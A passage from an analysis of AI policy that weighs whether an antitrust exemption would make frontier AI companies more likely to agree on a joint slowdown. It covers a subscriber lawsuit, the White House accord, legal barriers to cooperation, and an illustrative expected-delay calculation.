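On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

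The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

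The case looks weak. Three executives publicly praising a fourth's plan is poor evidence of an agreement, especially if the plan's author has written that parts of it need the government's help. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which looks hard because METR found in November that AI was still improving very fast. The reports from September cover only the filing, and federal courts often take more than three months to decide whether a case like this can even proceed.

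But a weak case can still influence companies. Since September, a lawyer who warns that talk of a slowdown might lead to a lawsuit can point to an actual lawsuit that followed such talk within a week, before anyone had signed anything.

#### The accord and the second essay

On 29 September Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company can take all three without making any agreement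 with a competitor about its products.

The accord could still make a later slowdown easier. If auditors get used to working inside every frontier company, they could check whether each one is keeping to a limit.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), concentrated on a proposed law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. As Felstead had pointed out in June, companies that slow down because a law requires it don't need an antitrust exemption. The essay also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone, which carry little antitrust risk.

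#### Agency guidance

The government could also reduce the doubt by saying how it would treat a joint slowdown. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, calling them outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*), so although he is suspicious of an exemption, he may not oppose guidance.

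In 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on cooperation between competitors, and RAND and several other research groups urged them to cover AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on AI security by about the start of August. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still recommending that the agencies issue such guidance.

### Whether legal doubt is a real barrier

The best evidence that antitrust law deters AI companies from cooperating concerns distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He said distillation had helped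 shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

All the American companies lose when a Chinese developer copies their models, so they have a commercial reason to work together. If they still didn't, rivalry wouldn't easily explain it, and their lawyers' caution would be a plausible cause.

But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, so he may have exaggerated the obstacle. The Just Security article relies partly on similar off-the-record complaints from employees. Its writers are also advocates who had drafted a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

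Legal obstacles that deter small-scale cooperation may not prevent a pause. A researcher who wants to warn a counterpart at another company about a flaw may give up when told to wait weeks for legal advice. Chief executives negotiating a pause would have the best lawyers available and a strong reason to wait for their advice, but those lawyers would be assessing a much legally riskier agreement.

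People who think the law already allows enough cooperation often have in mind smaller forms of it than a joint slowdown. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption. Felstead notes that they used models already on sale, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have seemed riskier.

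The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts specifically about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Another cited the Professional Engineers case as a reason courts might not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. This disagreement among antitrust specialists gives a company's lawyers good reason to be unsure.

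A business review letter would be of limited help. Such letters often take months, and they don't stop customers or states from suing. The September case was brought by customers.

The existing law on joint research probably wouldn't protect a joint pause either. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual harm. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, and a court would probably classify a pause as one.

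The evidence suggests that companies can already share a good deal of safety information, but that a binding agreement to slow down would carry a serious legal risk. Of the two, only such an agreement could delay AI by much.

#### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Ferguson objects that new regulations would keep newcomers out while an antitrust exemption let the existing companies stop competing with one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in keeping everyone's relative position the same.

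An antitrust exemption alone would protect the leaders less than Ferguson fears. If the four leading companies slowed down and a fifth did not, the fifth would catch up. The leaders would be protected only if the agreement or some regulation also held back companies not yet at the frontier. A forecaster who shares Ferguson's suspicion should therefore check whether the leaders also want limits on newcomers.

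Amodei's proposals on liability are some evidence against the suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with a new AI law, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from the law would be unlikely to ask for that. But one member of the Chamber of Commerce's panel warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. The details of any exemption would therefore matter more than the motives of the first company to ask for it.

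### Whether companies would slow down if they could

No company heeded the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. Felstead attributes this to mistrust, since no company could be confident that the others would pause too. An antitrust exemption would let companies promise each other to pause, but they would still need a way to make those promises trustworthy.

Those promises would be hard to check because counting chips would not reveal better algorithms. Someone would have to see the company's research from the inside. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and each of its competitors could do the same now without breaking antitrust law. If they don't, that will suggest something other than antitrust law is stopping them.

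China limits how long any American agreement could last. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include participation by developers in several countries, but a US antitrust exemption would not bring in Chinese companies. By the AI Futures Project's figures, a slowdown by American companies alone would gain at most about a year, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two.

Every company near the frontier would also have to join an agreement to slow down, because the delay would last only until the closest company outside the agreement caught up. SpaceX's AI company, for example, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, although Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first essay.

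Anthropic's offer of a 14-day waiting period gives some idea of how much it would do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of Claude before AI became decisively dangerous, as he optimistically supposes, the waiting periods would add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days,

and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

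The offer can support either side. Anthropic may be offering so little because it fears falling behind its competitors, in which case an agreement that bound them might persuade it to do much more. Or it may not want to slow down much. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a month-long delay to pretraining in the same essay as the offer. The delay suggests that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost without an agreement.

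### Estimating the effect of an exemption

An exemption matters only if it makes an agreement more likely. In the simplest case,

expected delay = [P(agreement with an exemption) − P(agreement without one)] × length of the delay.

A forecaster can split each probability into three parts: the chance that every important company is willing, the chance that willing companies can agree on terms and check compliance, and the chance that their lawyers then let them sign. An exemption mainly changes the last part. The table uses invented figures for three forecasters who all assume an agreement would delay the frontier by four months, or about 122 days.

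| Forecaster's view | Companies willing | Terms and checks work | Lawyers agree, without and with an exemption | Chance of an agreement, without and with | Expected delay from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law is the main barrier | 60% | 50% | 20%, 90% | 6%, 27% | 26 days |
| Rivalry is the main barrier | 10% | 30% | 20%, 90% | 0.6%, 2.7% | 3 days |
| The law already allows a pause | 60% | 50% | 80%, 90% | 24%, 27% | 4 days |

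The last two forecasters would value an exemption almost equally, but one expects no agreement whatever Congress does, while the other sees nearly a one in four chance of an agreement under existing law. The first two agree about the law, but their estimates differ tenfold because they disagree about the companies.

An exemption might also allow a longer agreement. Suppose the first forecaster thinks that companies without an exemption could risk only an informal arrangement, which would delay the frontier by 30 days. The expected delay from the exemption is then

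0.27 × 122 − 0.06 × 30 ≈ 31 days,

slightly more than before.

These figures assume that an exemption exists. Given how the White House, Ferguson and Hawley reacted, a forecaster might put the chance of getting one in time at 5%, which would reduce even the 31 days to about a day and a half. A large part of the problem is how long legislation takes. When companies were afraid to share information about cyberattacks, the agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, and Congress passed a law 20 months later, in December 2015. If the July 2026 bill took as long, it would become law in March 2028. At METR's current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about 47-fold in those 20 months.

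Forecasters must also assume the same chance of a serious incident for both probabilities, because an incident could confound the comparison by making both an exemption and an agreement more likely.

Letting companies discuss a slowdown affects catastrophic risk in ways other than delay, because they could also agree to disclose less about their failures or to resist stricter rules. The July bill is meant to prevent this by protecting only conduct that exclusively addresses the listed risks, and by letting the Justice Department ask a court to stop a joint delay that breaks antitrust law. Someone who doubts that officials would notice such abuses should lower their estimate of how much a joint slowdown would reduce catastrophic risk.

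The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much antitrust law has already sped AI up, but hardly any of that effect comes from any particular inquiry. Companies fear agreeing to slow down because of an 1890 statute that the federal government, states and private customers can all enforce, so the fear would remain even if the FTC closed every AI inquiry it had. For a market like Lifland's, a forecaster should count only the extra fear that the 2024 study caused. That was probably very small, since the study concerned investments and cloud contracts.

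The three views in the table would be easier to tell apart if several companies asked the Justice Department to review a specific, verifiable pause. Asking would at least show that they were willing to pause. If the department then said it would not object and they still did not sign, the likely reason would be rivalry or the remaining risk of private lawsuits. An antitrust exemption that also covered private lawsuits would show which of the two was stopping them.
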